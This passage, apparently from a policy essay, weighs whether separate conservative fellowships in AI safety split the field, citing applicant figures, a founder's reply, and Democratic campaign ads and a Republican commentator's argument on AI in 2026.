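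The other worry is that separate fellowships, groups and donors for conservatives will split AI safety into two movements that don't trust each other. A separate track can also hurt conservatives who are not on it. In the example of the 71 applicants, 17 had FAI's recommendation, and only 8 of the other 54 lean right. An employer would therefore put the chance that an applicant without the recommendation is conservative at 15 percent, down from 32 percent before. A young Republican who took a fellowship from an effective altruist funder in 2023, when it was the only one on offer, would look more suspect than before.

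Kremer answers that a joint group was tried and failed. "The left and the right operate in completely different ways," she told the Examiner. One group that lasted about a month is weak evidence, and R Street's evenings for aides of both parties suggest that people can at least learn together. But the objection assumes that conservatives would otherwise join the existing field, and hardly any have, according to the surveys. If FAI's fellows would have stayed out of AI policy without the fellowship, the separate track adds people to the field without dividing it.

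The parties are moving apart on AI for reasons that have little to do with fellowships. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races this year in which Democrats and their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account. It had found two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the big technology companies, was pleased with the result, but a Republican aide could conclude that the issue has become a Democratic one, as climate did.

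After 2010, Republicans concluded from Democrats' defeats that supporting climate policy loses elections. On AI safety, some Republicans so far want to compete with Democrats. Two days after this November's election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that the party had lost ground on AI safety and could win it back by 2028 if it turned Trump's AI accord into law. A young conservative who wants to work on AI safety could bring Spicer's piece to a job interview, where it may help more than a letter from a safety group.
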